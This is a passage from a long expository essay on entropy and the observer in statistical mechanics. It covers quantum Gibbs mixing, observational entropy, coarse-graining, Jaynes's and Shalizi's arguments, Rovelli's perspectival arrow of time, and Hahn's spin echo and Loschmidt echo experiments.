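An engine that works this way is not yet practical. The observer has to act on states in which huge numbers of cells are entangled, and Yadin and colleagues think that engineering this could be as hard as building a universal quantum computer. Someone who only counts the particles in each cell gets the classical result. Piccolini, Karczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Colloquium*, therefore treat the figure as an upper limit on the work. They contrast it with a proposed optical device in which two photon gases push on a movable mirror, which yields no work if the photons are identical. But identical photons correspond to the last column of the table, where all the spins are the same, and the predicted work there is also negligible for a large gas.

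The quantum model also softens the jump that puzzled Gibbs. The spins on the right can start out at any angle to those on the left, so the two gases can be partly alike. Yadin and colleagues find that the entropy of mixing grows smoothly with this angle.

Jaynes's restricted second law still holds, because the symmetry of the positions isn't one of the usual macrovariables. An onlooker who thought the gases were identical would again see heat turn entirely into work, but this time the trickster would never have touched the label.

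### Three colour-blind observers

The ignorant observer in this model can't reach the spins but may know all about them. To separate what an observer believes from what an observer can do, we need observers with the same equipment but different beliefs, like those in *Work and entropy of mixing in isolated quantum systems* (Bhattacharjee, Ray and Šafránek, 2025). The paper considers a box that contains equal numbers of blue and red particles and has no contact with a heat bath. One observer, Rick, can count the particles of each colour on each side. Three versions of another observer, Morty, can't see colour and can only count the total on each side. Morty 1 knows how many blue particles there are in all, Morty 2 knows only that there are two colours, and Morty 3 thinks that all the particles are the same.

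Bhattacharjee and colleagues use observational entropy, which adds the uncertainty about the outcome of a measurement to the average logarithm of the number of microstates behind each outcome. All the blue particles start on the left and all the red ones on the right. Measured from a common baseline and leaving out small corrections, the entropies in bits per particle are:

| Observer | Before mixing | After mixing | Change |
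|---|---|---|---|
| Rick | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Morty 1 and Morty 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Morty 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When Morty 3 learns that there are two colours, the entropy he assigns rises by 1 bit per particle, even though he knows more. The rise is the same before and after mixing, and it doesn't let him extract any more work. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that Morty 2 and Morty 3 extract the same amount, given some assumptions, the most demanding of which is that a particle's energy doesn't depend on its colour. Rick extracts more than either of them, by about four fifths of NkT ln 2 for an ideal gas of N particles. He doesn't gain the full NkT ln 2 because the isolated gas cools as it gives up energy. Before mixing, Morty 3 assigns the same entropy as Rick, but only because he has overlooked half of the possibilities for each particle, and he can't extract as much work as Rick does.

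Neither the Mortys nor the ignorant observer of Yadin and colleagues can see the label, but none of the Mortys can match that observer. The Mortys' equipment records only how many particles are on each side, and their procedure for extracting work begins by scrambling everything they haven't measured, including the symmetry of the positions. The ignorant observer has equipment that can measure that symmetry and use it.

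The entropy of mixing is therefore zero for anyone who can perform no operation whose result depends on the difference between the gases. Saying that ignorance removes it is misleading. Not knowing that there are two gases makes no difference to the work, as Morty 2 and Morty 3 show. Being unable to read the label removes the entropy of mixing in classical physics, but not always in quantum physics.

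## Milk spreading through coffee

When someone removes the wall between two gases, the gases mix and their entropy rises by an amount physicists can calculate. Explaining why it rises is harder, especially for anyone who thinks entropy measures missing information. Milk poured into black coffee also spreads through the whole cup and never gathers into a blob again. If 10 grams of milk end up in 200 millilitres of liquid, the entropy of the milk's lactose rises by about 0.04 J/K, because each of its 9 × 10²⁰ molecules has twenty times as much room as before.

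In *Time and Chance*, Albert argues that our ignorance of the exact microstate doesn't help to make milk dissolve in coffee. If probabilities have something to do with how things turn out in the world, he reasons, then we can't learn which microstates are more probable from knowing only that the milk is in the middle of the cup, because the arrangement of the molecules doesn't depend on what we have looked into. If, on the other hand, probabilities have nothing to do with how things turn out, they can't explain why the milk dissolves.

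Jaynes and his followers use probabilities to infer what the molecules will do, and don't claim that ignorance moves them. Under the laws of mechanics, though, an ideal observer's ignorance of the microstate doesn't grow as the milk spreads, which is a further difficulty for their view.

### Why the Gibbs entropy stays the same

A particle bounces back and forth without friction in a one-dimensional box. We know that it starts in the left half with a speed below some limit. On a graph of position against momentum, the possible starting points fill a rectangle that covers half of the available area. A faster particle would travel further in the same time, so the rectangle slants into a parallelogram with the same base and height, and therefore the same area. After many bounces, the region consists of thin slanted bands with empty bands between them, but it still covers exactly half of the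 available area. If the box is one metre long, the bands of possible velocities at any given place are 1 metre per second wide after one second and 0.3 millimetres per second wide after an hour.

Liouville's theorem states that the same holds for every isolated system in classical mechanics. If H is the energy, the position x changes at the rate ∂H/∂p and the momentum p at the rate −∂H/∂x. A small patch of the graph therefore stretches along the position axis at the relative rate ∂²H/∂x∂p and shrinks along the momentum axis at the same rate, so its area stays constant. With many particles, the phase volume stays constant for the same reason.

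The patch also keeps its probability, because each starting point in it leads to exactly one later point. The probability density around each moving point therefore stays constant. So does the Gibbs entropy, which depends only on how much phase volume has each density. The von Neumann entropy of an isolated quantum system is constant too.

So an observer who knew where the milk started, and could solve the equations of motion for every molecule, would be exactly as uncertain about the microstate an hour later as at the start. The 0.04 J/K increase appears only after coarse-graining. In the one-dimensional box, for example, an instrument that measures velocities only to the nearest metre per second can't detect the bands after an hour. Each cell it can resolve is half full, and the particle seems equally likely to be anywhere.

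### Eight microstates

A system with eight microstates is small enough to follow completely. Microstates 1 to 4 are on the left and 5 to 8 are on the right. Each step swaps 3 with 5 and 4 with 6, and leaves the others unchanged. The step is reversible, as real laws of motion are, because no two microstates lead to the same one.

The system starts on the left, with probability 1/4 for each of the four microstates there. After the step, it is in microstate 1, 2, 5 or 6, again with probability 1/4 each. The fine-grained entropy, which treats all eight microstates separately, is ln 4 before and after the step. An observer who can only distinguish left from right gives each side a probability of 1/2 after the step. Spreading that evenly over the four microstates on each side gives each microstate a probability of 1/8, so the entropy calculated this way rises from ln 4 to ln 8, or from 1.39 to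 2.08 nats.

Other partitions of the same eight microstates give different results:

| Outcomes distinguished | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|
| Every microstate | ln 4 | ln 4 |
| Left or right | ln 4 | ln 8 |
| Odd or even number | ln 8 | ln 8 |
| 1, 2, 5, 6 or 3, 4, 7, 8 | ln 8 | ln 4 |

The microstates move the same way in every row, whatever the partition, but the choice of partition determines whether the entropy rises, stays the same or falls.

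Coarse-graining also discards information that may matter later. If the same step happens again, the system returns to the left. The fine-grained distribution predicts this return, but someone who replaces it with 1/8 for every microstate expects the system to stay spread over both sides. In a cup of coffee the discarded details almost never have a visible effect, although spin echoes show that in some materials they do.

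### An entropy for a stated measurement

Observational entropy makes the dependence on a partition explicit. If a measurement has outcomes i with probabilities pᵢ, and outcome i covers Vᵢ microstates, then in units of k

S = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/Vᵢ) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln Vᵢ

The first sum on the right is the Shannon entropy of the outcome, and the second is the average Boltzmann entropy of the macrostate that the measurement would find. For the left-right measurement after the step, they are ln 2 and ln 4, which add up to ln 8. *A brief introduction to observational entropy* (Šafránek, Aguirre and colleagues, 2021) explains why neither term is sufficient by itself. With only two outcomes, the Shannon term can't exceed ln 2 however large the system is, and if the measurement separates every microstate, the Boltzmann term is always zero.

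The idea goes back to a 1929 paper by von Neumann. He was dissatisfied with the entropy that now bears his name because it assumes "an observer who can carry out all measurements that are possible in principle". For that observer, even a hot gas can have zero entropy. His alternative, which he credited to conversations with the physicist Eugene Wigner, assumes a macroscopic observer. *Macroscopicity and observational deficit in states, operations, and correlations* (Nagasawa, Wakakuwa and colleagues, 2026) describes this observer as a list of all the quantities that someone can measure at the same time. States that give the same probabilities for those quantities have the same macroscopic entropy.

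Observational entropy is never less than the Gibbs entropy. The two are equal if the probability is spread evenly within each macrostate, as it was over the four microstates on the left. This gives a short proof of a second law. If the distribution starts out even in this way, the two entropies start out equal. The Gibbs entropy then stays constant by Liouville's theorem, so the observational entropy, which is never less, can't fall below its starting value. The proof doesn't apply to the last row of the table, because the starting distribution was uneven within both of those cells.

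Šafránek, Aguirre and Deutsch (2019), in *Classical dynamical coarse-grained entropy and comparison with the quantum version*, look for an entropy that tracks a gas as it expands into an empty chamber. The usual equilibrium formula depends on the volume available to the gas, so its value jumps as soon as someone removes the barrier, before any molecule has crossed. But at that moment it should still be possible to get work from the gas. With suitable measurements of local quantities, the observational entropy does not change when the barrier is removed, rises as the gas spreads, and approaches the thermodynamic value at the end.

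Schindler, Strasberg and colleagues (2025), in *Unification of observational entropy with maximum entropy principles*, combine the measurement with a prior, which is a distribution that represents what someone knows before measuring. They obtain the prior by applying Jaynes's maximum entropy principle to the known constraints. If it has entropy S(prior) and gives outcome i the probability qᵢ, the new entropy is

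S = S(prior) − Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The sum is the relative entropy between the actual and the expected outcomes, so it quantifies what the measurement adds to the prior. If nobody measures anything, the sum is zero, leaving Jaynes's maximum entropy. If the prior gives every microstate the same probability, the formula reduces to ordinary observational entropy. Boltzmann's, Gibbs's and von Neumann's theorems about increasing entropy are special cases, each with its own measurement and prior.

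The prior is needed because constraints can make the number of microstates in a macrostate misleading. Suppose there are 100 microstates on the left and 10 on the right, but energy conservation lets the system reach only 1 on the left and 9 on the right. If it starts on the left, we will usually find it on the right later. The Boltzmann entropy then falls from ln 100 to ln 10 if we count every microstate, but rises from 0 to ln 9 if we count only those the system can reach. Schindler and colleagues find that we can expect entropy to rise only if the measurement can't easily distinguish the prior from the system's long-run average behaviour. That average depends on the equations of motion, so a prior can be wrong for a given system even if it accurately reflects what somebody knows.

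In this work, a measurement and a prior take the place of the observer. Nagasawa and colleagues call this pair an "inferential reference frame", which fits the earlier comparison with velocity.

### Larger macrostates

None of these definitions explains why milk spreads. Boltzmann's followers explain it by the sizes of the macrostates. Vastly more microstates have milk throughout the cup than in one place, and nearly all the microstates in the small macrostate lead into larger macrostates.

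One system with eight microstates is too small to illustrate this, because left and right contain equally many microstates. But 100 such systems, all starting on the left, have 4¹⁰⁰ possible microstates between them. After one step, 96 per cent of these lead to between 40 and 60 systems on the left, and only about one in 10³⁰ leaves all 100 there. The macrostate with exactly 50 on the left contains 10²⁹ times as many microstates as the one with all 100 on the left. A second step would return every system to the left, so the example can't explain why milk stays mixed, which requires the molecules to move in a much more complicated way.

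Albert calls the standard arguments for this "crude stabs" that together are very suggestive, but he doesn't claim to have proved it. One of the arguments assumes that a typical system eventually visits every region of its available phase space in proportion to the region's size. Albert reports that mathematicians have proved this assumption for three hard spheres in a rectangular box, but that such proofs are difficult to find.

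The explanation also needs a rule that connects volume with probability, since a tiny minority of microstates would make the milk gather again. Albert's rule is that the probability of a system being in any part of its macrostate is proportional to that part's volume. He takes this to be an empirical fact. The rule would be false if it applied to every description of a system. Given only that a flat contains a spatula, the spatula is much more likely to be in a kitchen drawer than in the bathtub, although the bathtub is larger. Likewise, glasses of water in warm rooms often contain ice, which would be practically impossible if every microstate of a glass of water were equally probable. Albert therefore applies the rule only to macrostates, though he calls this restriction crude.

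The review of *Time and Chance* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* connects the rule with experience. If a probability function gave a high probability to milk separating from coffee after mixing, we would soon learn that it was a bad one. On this account, Albert's probabilities are objective and depend in some way on how often things actually happen.

Volume is only one way to measure a set of microstates, just as distance and squared distance were two ways to measure a set of positions on the ruler. Albert accepts that there are infinitely many such measures, but he thinks the choice hardly matters here. The abnormal microstates, which would make the milk gather into a blob, are rare and scattered through the macrostate in extremely small clusters, so any measure that varies smoothly will give them almost no weight.

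Bartolotta, Carroll and colleagues (2015), in *The Bayesian Second Law of Thermodynamics*, call the choice of macrostates subjective but, like Goldstein and colleagues, regard the entropy as objective once the macrostates are chosen. Albert points out that most ways of dividing phase space don't lead to simple laws. If we divided the microstates of coffee into cells at random, knowing the present cell would barely help us predict the next one. Temperature and local concentration do obey simple laws, and Albert thinks it is no coincidence that our senses respond to such quantities. So even if people choose the macrostates, whether their choice leads to a working thermodynamics depends on the coffee.

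On this view, the observer plays no part in making the milk spread. But the account is incomplete, because the same reasoning applies to the past. Most microstates compatible with half-mixed coffee also come from coffee that was more thoroughly mixed a minute earlier. Coarse-graining has the same problem, since anyone can smooth the present distribution and then calculate backwards. *The Five Problems of Irreversibility* (2020) discusses such "backwards coarse-graining", which implies that entropy was higher in the past, contrary to all observation. A common solution is to assume that the universe began in a state of very low entropy and to apply the statistical rule there. Nobody can then calculate further back, because the initial state has no past. This assumption, often called the Past Hypothesis, doesn't refer to observers either.

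### Experiments that work every time

In his 1965 paper, Jaynes rejects coarse-graining as an explanation of why entropy increases. He argues that the increase it produces comes entirely from an "artificial" operation and that its size depends on the choice of cells. The fine-grained and coarse-grained distributions also give the same predictions for large-scale quantities, and in his view the measured entropy depends only on those quantities.

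Jaynes turns Liouville's theorem from an obstacle into the basis of his own proof. An experimenter prepares a system by fixing a few macrovariables, and W₀ is the phase volume of the microstates compatible with them. Each time he repeats the experiment, the system starts somewhere else in this region. The laws of motion carry the region to a new one of a different shape but the same volume. If the experiment ends with the same macrovariables every time, the whole new region must fit inside the final macrostate, whose volume is W′. Therefore

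W′ ≥ W₀

and the entropy k log W can't have fallen. No reversible motion can take all four microstates on the left into a macrostate that has room for only three.

This argument applies to milk. The mixed macrostate is larger than the unmixed one by a factor of 20 for each lactose molecule, so the total factor has about 10²¹ digits. If an experimenter can prepare only "mixed coffee", no procedure that manipulates the cup as a whole can take all the possible microstates into the smaller macrostate. Such a procedure can work for at most a fraction W′/W₀ of the starting microstates, which is one divided by that total factor.

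The conclusion doesn't depend on what anyone believes. If the experimenter wrongly thinks he controls the position of every molecule, his results will still vary within the same region. Jaynes says W₀ can be interpreted as reflecting either ignorance or lack of control, and thinks lack of control may be more relevant. In this argument the observer is someone who can prepare a system in some ways but not in others.

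The inequality explains why nobody can reliably unmix coffee by stirring it, but not why it mixes. Milk that stayed where it was would also satisfy W′ ≥ W₀. To explain the mixing, Jaynes needs the motion of the molecules, as Boltzmann's followers do. He also needs macrostates, since W′ counts every microstate compatible with the final measurements, including those this experiment could never have produced. Counting them ignores fine details much as coarse-graining does, though Jaynes bases the partition on the quantities the experimenter measures. His criticism is fair for arbitrary cells, such as odd and even numbers, but has less force against Boltzmann's macrostates.

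Liouville's theorem has no preferred direction in time, so the direction in Jaynes's proof comes from the experimenter, who can choose how an experiment begins but has to wait to see how it ends. Jaynes also requires the system to start in complete equilibrium. Otherwise its past may have left it in an unusual microstate that its macrovariables don't reveal. The only practical test he offers is to leave the system alone until nothing more changes, and the experimenter can learn only from experience how long that takes.

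### What the coffee acts on

Rovelli (2015), in *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?*, agrees with Albert that what he knows about the molecules in a cup of tea doesn't cause it to cool. He also thinks that entropy depends on a partition, but that another physical system determines the partition, as the machine with the gate did for the coin. For coffee, that system could be a light sensor with a lamp on the other side of the glass. The current in the sensor depends on how much milk is in the path of the beam, and hardly at all on which droplets are there.

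*Relative information at the foundation of physics* draws the same conclusion from a box of balls that are each black or white, and charged or neutral. If all the white balls are on the left and the charges are random, the arrangement has low entropy for a device that responds only to colour and high entropy for one that responds only to charge. If the charged balls are on the left and the colours are random, the reverse is true. The entropies differ because the devices respond to different properties, not because of a malfunction or a subjective judgement.

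This answers the question of who chooses the macrostates, but it doesn't replace Boltzmann's explanation. The sensor's design determines which entropy is relevant to it. That entropy rises because most microstates with milk in one place lead to microstates with milk spread throughout the coffee.

Rovelli goes further and suggests that the direction of time may depend on such couplings. Suppose we film a box of moving balls from noon until one o'clock. On the film, we colour yellow all the balls that are in the right half at noon. The average position of the yellow balls starts well to the right and drifts to the middle, so the entropy defined by this average rises. Then we colour red all the balls that are in the left half at one o'clock. The red balls start scattered and end up together on the left, so the entropy defined by their average position falls during the same motion. The partition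 in the last row of the table, which separates 1, 2, 5 and 6 from the rest, works the same way.

Rovelli replaces the colours with physical interactions by adding one tiny ball for every possible subset of the large balls. Each tiny ball is attracted only to the large balls in its subset. The entropy of the rest of the box rises with time relative to some tiny balls and falls relative to others. He conjectures that the universe may have had low entropy in the past only relative to systems like us, and that its microstate was not unusual.

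Albert objected that nature has only a few kinds of interaction, not a separate force for every subset. Rovelli replies that a single interaction can couple systems in countless ways. For example, a radio picks one band out of all the electromagnetic waves around it, and our eyes reduce those waves to three variables. The physicist Robert Wald objected that even with a well-chosen partition, the entropy would reach its maximum almost at once. Rovelli replies that this can take far longer than a molecular collision, and that the visible universe is still far from equilibrium. He admits that his idea shifts the problem to explaining why we belong to a system with such a special coupling. He answers that memory and life can exist only in such systems.

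The conjecture is much less secure than the claim about the sensor. Rovelli's box needs about 10³⁰ tiny balls to include every subset of 100 large ones, and we can identify the tiny ball for which entropy falls only after seeing how the motion ends. Someone building a light sensor does so before pouring the milk, and doesn't choose which droplets it responds to based on where they will be an hour later. If the coupling doesn't depend on the outcome, the entropy of the coffee practically always rises.

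### An observer who keeps looking

The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives a different argument against identifying thermodynamic entropy with an observer's uncertainty. Shalizi, in *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic* (2004), starts from three assumptions:

- The laws of motion are reversible.
- The observer updates probabilities by Bayes's rule.
- The thermodynamic entropy is the uncertainty of the observer's distribution over microstates.

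Between measurements, the observer's uncertainty stays the same by Liouville's theorem. A measurement can't raise it on average, as the search for the key illustrated, and will usually lower it. The entropy should therefore fall on average as long as someone keeps looking. Shalizi remarks that, by this reasoning, watching a pot closely enough would keep it from boiling. In the system with eight microstates, the observer's entropy is still ln 4 after the step. Checking which side the system is on lowers it to ln 2, because the system must be in 1 or 2 if it is on the left and in 5 or 6 if it is on the right.

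The predicted fall would be very small. An observer who recorded a megabyte of measurements every second for a year would reduce the entropy she assigns by at most about 2 × 10⁻⁹ J/K, while the entropy of the lactose rises by 0.04 J/K. The serious problem is that the entropy she assigns doesn't include that rise.

One could avoid this problem by giving up reversible laws, but Shalizi thinks doing so assumes what the theory was supposed to explain. Even if the microscopic motion added uncertainty, nothing guarantees that it would always add more than the measurements remove.

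Jaynes in effect gives up continuous updating by Bayes's rule. After the experiment he applies the maximum entropy principle to the new values of the macrovariables alone, which discards what he knew about the start. Shalizi objects that this is bad inference, because someone who knows the macrovariables at both times should use both sets of values. The largest entropy consistent with both sets can't exceed the largest entropy consistent with the earlier set alone. Jaynes himself insists on using a system's history to explain spin echoes. One could reply that nobody can calculate what the history of 10²³ molecules implies for their present positions, so ignoring it does no harm. Shalizi answers that ignoring it is safe only if the motion mixes the microstates thoroughly, and Jaynes's approach was supposed to avoid such assumptions. The reply would also make the coffee's entropy depend on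 the observer's computing power.

Another reply is that the calculation should include the observer's memory, since recording a measurement has physical effects. Including it may preserve the second law for the coffee and the observer together. But chemists also find that the entropy of the coffee alone rises, without measuring anyone's memory.

Bartolotta and colleagues keep Bayesian updating but apply the law to a different quantity. When their experimenter measures a system at the end, she also updates her beliefs about its starting state. At each time they calculate the cross entropy, which is the average surprise of someone who uses the old probabilities when the updated ones are correct. They prove that the change in cross entropy plus the average of a generalised heat flow out of the system is never negative. If the observer of the eight microstates finds the system on the left, she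 can infer that it also started in 1 or 2. Her old distribution gave each possible microstate a probability of 1/4 at both times, so the cross entropy stays at ln 4.

But it doesn't rise either, and it never can for an isolated system with reversible laws. In their version of the law, irreversibility comes from surroundings that the experimenter can't follow. Their example is an egg that breaks on the floor. If someone reversed the velocities of all the egg's particles but left its surroundings alone, the egg would almost certainly stay broken. This describes an egg well, or a small system in a heat bath, but it doesn't explain the rise in a perfectly insulated flask of coffee, where milk would also spread.

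Shalizi would give up the third assumption. He takes thermodynamic entropy to be the logarithm of the phase volume compatible with the present macrostate, regardless of what else anyone remembers or infers. So an observer who finds the system on the left after the step gives it an entropy of ln 4 again, because the macrostate "left" still has four microstates. He adds that people can accept this and still treat probabilities as degrees of belief.

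A defender of the informational view can accept a version of Shalizi's solution by asking what the extra information can be used to do. Myrvold defines the entropy difference between two states relative to a set of available manipulations. Each manipulation that takes the system from one state to the other has a total of heat received divided by temperature, and the entropy difference is the smallest number that none of these totals exceeds. Remembering something about the milk affects this number only if one of the manipulations uses that information. Suppose one person poured milk into the left side of a cup and another poured it into the right. By Liouville's theorem, their mixed cups occupy regions of phase space that don't overlap, so an ideal reasoner who remembered the pouring would assign the two cups different probability distributions. In principle, an experimenter who could reverse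 every molecule's motion could bring the lactose back together, then get about 11 joules of work by letting it spread again through a selective membrane. With only a spoon and a thermometer, nobody can make use of the difference between the cups, so both have the same thermodynamic entropy.

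## Spins that fall out of step and return

Milk that has spread through coffee stays mixed, but in 1950 the physicist Erwin Hahn found a system in which a single pulse of radio waves restores order that seemed to have vanished.

### Hahn's experiment

The nucleus of a hydrogen atom is a proton, which has a spin and behaves like a tiny magnet. In a magnetic field, a tilted spin precesses, turning around the field's direction like the axis of a leaning top. The stronger the field, the faster it turns. Hahn (1950), in *Spin Echoes*, worked mainly with liquids such as glycerine and water, in a field of about 0.7 tesla, where protons precess 30 million times a second.

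At first, the combined magnetism of the spins, called the magnetization, points along the field. A short pulse of radio waves tips it to a right angle with the field. As it rotates around the field, it induces a voltage in a coil around the sample, and this voltage is the signal.

The signal soon fades because the field isn't quite uniform. In one of Hahn's water samples, the field varied by about 0.2 gauss, or 3 parts in 100,000, over 3 to 4 millimetres. Protons where the field was strongest made about 850 more turns a second than those where it was weakest. After a few milliseconds the spins pointed in every direction around the circle, so their contributions to the signal cancelled.

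Hahn then applied a second, identical pulse. The signal reappeared by itself after a further delay equal to the interval between the pulses. In one experiment with glycerine, the pulses were half a millisecond apart, so this "spin echo" came one millisecond after the first pulse.

The echo is weaker than the original signal. Two quarter-turn pulses realign the spins only partly, and by Hahn's formula this alone halves the signal. Doubling the second pulse to a half turn should realign them completely. When Hahn tried this, the echo grew stronger, but the pulse was too uneven across the sample to restore the full signal.

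Other losses grow with time. Neighbouring particles disturb each spin's precession at random, which reduces the echo by a factor of e (about 2.7) in a time called T₂. Hahn measured a T₂ of 23 milliseconds for glycerine and 14 for water containing an iron salt. For the iron solution, he lengthened the interval between the pulses in steps of 1/300 of a second, so each echo came 2/300 of a second later than the one before and was about 62 per cent as high. In pure water, the echo shrank mostly because molecules drifted to places where the field was different.

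### Four precession rates

A model with four equal groups of spins shows why the signal returns. All the spins start at 0°. The second pulse rotates them by a half turn about that direction, which changes every angle to its negative, just as turning over a transparent clock face about the line from 12 to 6 moves 2 o'clock to 10 o'clock. We subtract the rotation that all the groups share, so the table gives only their differences in rate.

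| Rate (degrees per millisecond) | Angle at 1 ms | Angle just after the second pulse | Angle at 2 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70° | −70° | 0° |
| 160 | 160° | −160° | 0° |
| 250 | 250° | −250° | 0° |
| 340 | 340° | −340° | 0° |

At 1 millisecond the groups are a quarter turn apart and their magnetism cancels. The pulse puts the fastest group furthest behind, and every group makes up its own deficit in the next millisecond. This works for any number of rates and any interval, provided each spin keeps its rate. (Four evenly spaced rates would also bring the groups together after 4 milliseconds without a pulse. With the continuous range of rates in a real sample, this wouldn't happen in any practical time.)

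Now suppose we pick one spin at random. Our uncertainty about it, in bits, is as follows:

| | Start | 1 ms | 2 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Rate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Direction and rate together | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Direction, once the rate is known | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who considers only the directions sees complete disorder at 1 millisecond. But each spin's rate still determines its direction, so the order has become a 2-bit correlation between rate and direction. In Hahn's samples, a proton's rate depended on its position in the field, and rotating the sample slightly during the experiment made the echo much weaker.

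### The entropy while the signal is absent

An observer who sees only that the magnetization is zero will treat all spin directions as equally probable, which gives the highest possible entropy. Someone who knows about the first pulse and has the equipment for a second will say that the entropy of the spins is still as low as it was at the start.

The two values are very close because, at room temperature, only about two more protons in a million point along Hahn's field than against it. The whole signal depends on this small excess. For a mole of protons, the entropies differ by about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ J/K. At 300 kelvin, the second observer could in principle extract at most 7 billionths of a joule of extra work by waiting for the echo and then using another pulse to turn the spins back along the field.

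Jaynes calls the echo a "gross violation" of any version of the second law that ignores a system's past. This is one reason he requires a process to start from complete equilibrium. His proof still works if W₀ is the volume of the small region of phase space to which the first pulse confines the spins. The region's volume stays the same while the signal fades, so the second pulse and the motion after it can bring the whole region back into the small macrostate of aligned spins. The proof would fail only if W₀ were the volume of the much larger macrostate "no signal".

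Jaynes adds that knowledge of a system's past can partly make up for ignorance of its present microstate. The past affects what the spins will do only through their present directions and rates. Nobody can list these for every proton, but knowing about the first pulse is a practical way to learn how the spins are correlated.

The glycerine figures also show why it is hard to tell when a system has reached equilibrium. A few milliseconds after the first pulse, an experimenter watching the coil would see no change, although most of the order could still return. An echo due 0.23 seconds after the first pulse, or ten times T₂, would be only about 1/20,000 as strong as it would be without T₂ decay.

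### Does the echo refute coarse-graining?

John Blatt argued in 1959 that defenders of coarse-grained entropy rely on the assumption that large-scale experiments can't detect fine details. In Hahn's experiment those details produce a large-scale signal, so Blatt concluded that coarse-graining can't be part of the foundations of statistical mechanics.

Ridderbos and Redhead developed the objection in *The Spin-Echo Experiments and the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (1998). *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) divides their case into two arguments. First, replacing the spins' distribution with a smooth one erases the correlation between direction and rate, which makes the echo look "completely miraculous". Second, if experiments measure the coarse-grained entropy, the echo violates the second law, because that entropy falls after the second pulse,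 while the sample is isolated.

Ridderbos and Redhead, like Blatt, attribute irreversibility to disturbances from a system's surroundings. This explanation fits the gradual loss of the spin echo in a liquid, but not the spreading of milk in an insulated flask.

In *The Spin-Echo System Reconsidered*, Lavis (2004) answers the first argument with a simulation of 500 magnets that precess at different rates. Lavis evolves the full distribution, not the smoothed one, and calculates the coarse-grained entropy from it at each moment. The entropy rises, then falls after the reversal as the magnets realign. As with the eight microstates, the return seems miraculous only to someone who predicts from the smoothed distribution.

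Lavis replies that the second argument depends on which second law one means. If the law is only that entropy is very likely to rise, the echo is one of the rare exceptions, and the experimenter has found a clever way to produce it. Setting each spin by hand to a direction from which it would realign would be hopelessly difficult, so the experimenter lets the spins spread out from alignment and then reflects their directions. Lavis also gave the magnets small random changes in rate at the reversal, and most of the magnetization did not return.

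I think Lavis is right that coarse-grained entropy can still be calculated. But Blatt's argument refutes the common view that the details can be ignored because an experimenter can't observe them, since the experimenter may still be able to use them.

### An outside pulse, or the wrong variables

The second pulse comes from outside, so the entropy doesn't fall spontaneously, and one might defend the second law on that ground. But the pulse, which makes the spins return, doesn't create the order they recover or explain why the sample still had any. In the model, the pulse leaves the total magnetization at zero, and the signal grows afterwards without further intervention. The same pulse would produce no echo in a sample whose spins were uncorrelated with their rates.

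In *Consistent thermodynamics for spin echoes*, Anastopoulos and Savvidou (2010) argue that the apparent violation comes from a poor choice of macrovariables. Because the field makes protons in different places turn at different rates, they define the macrostate by the number of particles with each combination of position, momentum and spin direction. For spins that don't interact, the entropy then stays constant from the first pulse to the echo, as the joint entropy of direction and rate does in the model. When they include random disturbances, the total entropy of the spins and their surroundings rises throughout, and it rises more when the echo is weaker.

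They conclude that macrostates aren't subjective, because the correlation between position and direction matters even though the coil can't measure it directly. This is a good reason to include position, but the result still depends on how finely one divides position into cells. Hahn estimated that the field in a water sample changed by 0.9 gauss per centimetre. After 10 milliseconds, two protons a quarter of a millimetre apart would be a full turn out of step. Cells that wide would hide the correlation, and the entropy would rise. The longer one waits, the thinner the cells must be for the entropy to stay constant.

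### Spins that act on one another

The protons in the simple model don't affect each other, so the model doesn't show whether echoes are possible in a system whose parts interact. In 1876 Josef Loschmidt objected to Boltzmann that a gas would retrace its path to a state of lower entropy if all its velocities were reversed. According to *Loschmidt Echo* (2012), Hahn soon recognised his procedure as a version of this reversal. In *More on the demons of thermodynamics* (2023), Jeener objects to the comparison because Hahn's explanation involves only independent spins in an uneven field.

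By the early 1970s, experimenters could reverse the effects of interactions too. In *Spin Echoes and Loschmidt's Paradox*, Waugh, Rhim and Pines describe a method for solids, where each nuclear spin is affected by the magnetism of its neighbours. They apply a strong radio-frequency field between two quarter-turn pulses. On average, this makes the spins evolve as if their interactions had the opposite sign and half the strength, so reversing the evolution takes twice as long as the evolution itself. The signal returns even though the spins have been interacting throughout.

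Experimenters who had only Hahn's pulses could not reverse the disorder due to these interactions. The new sequence made it reversible, much as the selective pistons in Jaynes's story made the mixing of two argons reversible. Hahn also suggested using a strong magnetic field to reverse the motion of all the particles in a charged gas confined to a plane, whatever their speeds, but nobody has a comparable operation for the molecules in coffee.

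The return is never perfect. *Loschmidt echo in many-spin systems* (2015) attributes this to imperfect pulses and degrees of freedom the experimenter doesn't control. *Dynamics of Loschmidt echoes and fidelity decay* describes an experiment on ferrocene crystals in which researchers used a carbon-13 nucleus to magnetize a nearby proton. They let the magnetization spread through the other protons, reversed the interactions, and used the same carbon nucleus to measure how much came back. The longer they waited before the reversal, the less came back.

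In sufficiently pure systems, the rate at which the echo fades stops depending on the interactions that experimenters fail to reverse, even though one would expect reducing them to make the echo last longer. *Operational inaccessibility and the arrow of time in chaotic quantum systems* (2025) takes this as evidence that the spins' own dynamics, rather than outside noise, cause the loss. But those dynamics would return the spins exactly if the reversal were exact, so they must be amplifying some error. *Dynamics of Loschmidt echoes and fidelity decay* reports an interpretation in which the energy levels of many interacting spins lie so close together that almost any small error is enough to make the echo fade. On this interpretation, the dynamics determine how fast the echo fades, but only because the experimenter's control is imperfect.

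### Beliefs and pulses

Waugh and colleagues contrast two imaginary beings. Maxwell's demon sorts molecules one at a time, whatever the gas has done before. "Loschmidt's demon" acts on the whole system at once to restore an earlier state. It has to know the laws that govern the system's motion, but not the earlier state itself.

An experimenter doesn't even need the demon's knowledge if someone else has built the pulse generator. We can therefore vary the sample, the experimenter's belief and the pulse separately:

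| Sample without a signal | Experimenter's belief | Half-turn pulse | Echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently aligned | Recently aligned | Yes | Yes |
| Recently aligned | Fully disordered | Yes | Yes |
| Recently aligned | Recently aligned | No | No |
| Fully disordered | Recently aligned | Yes | No |

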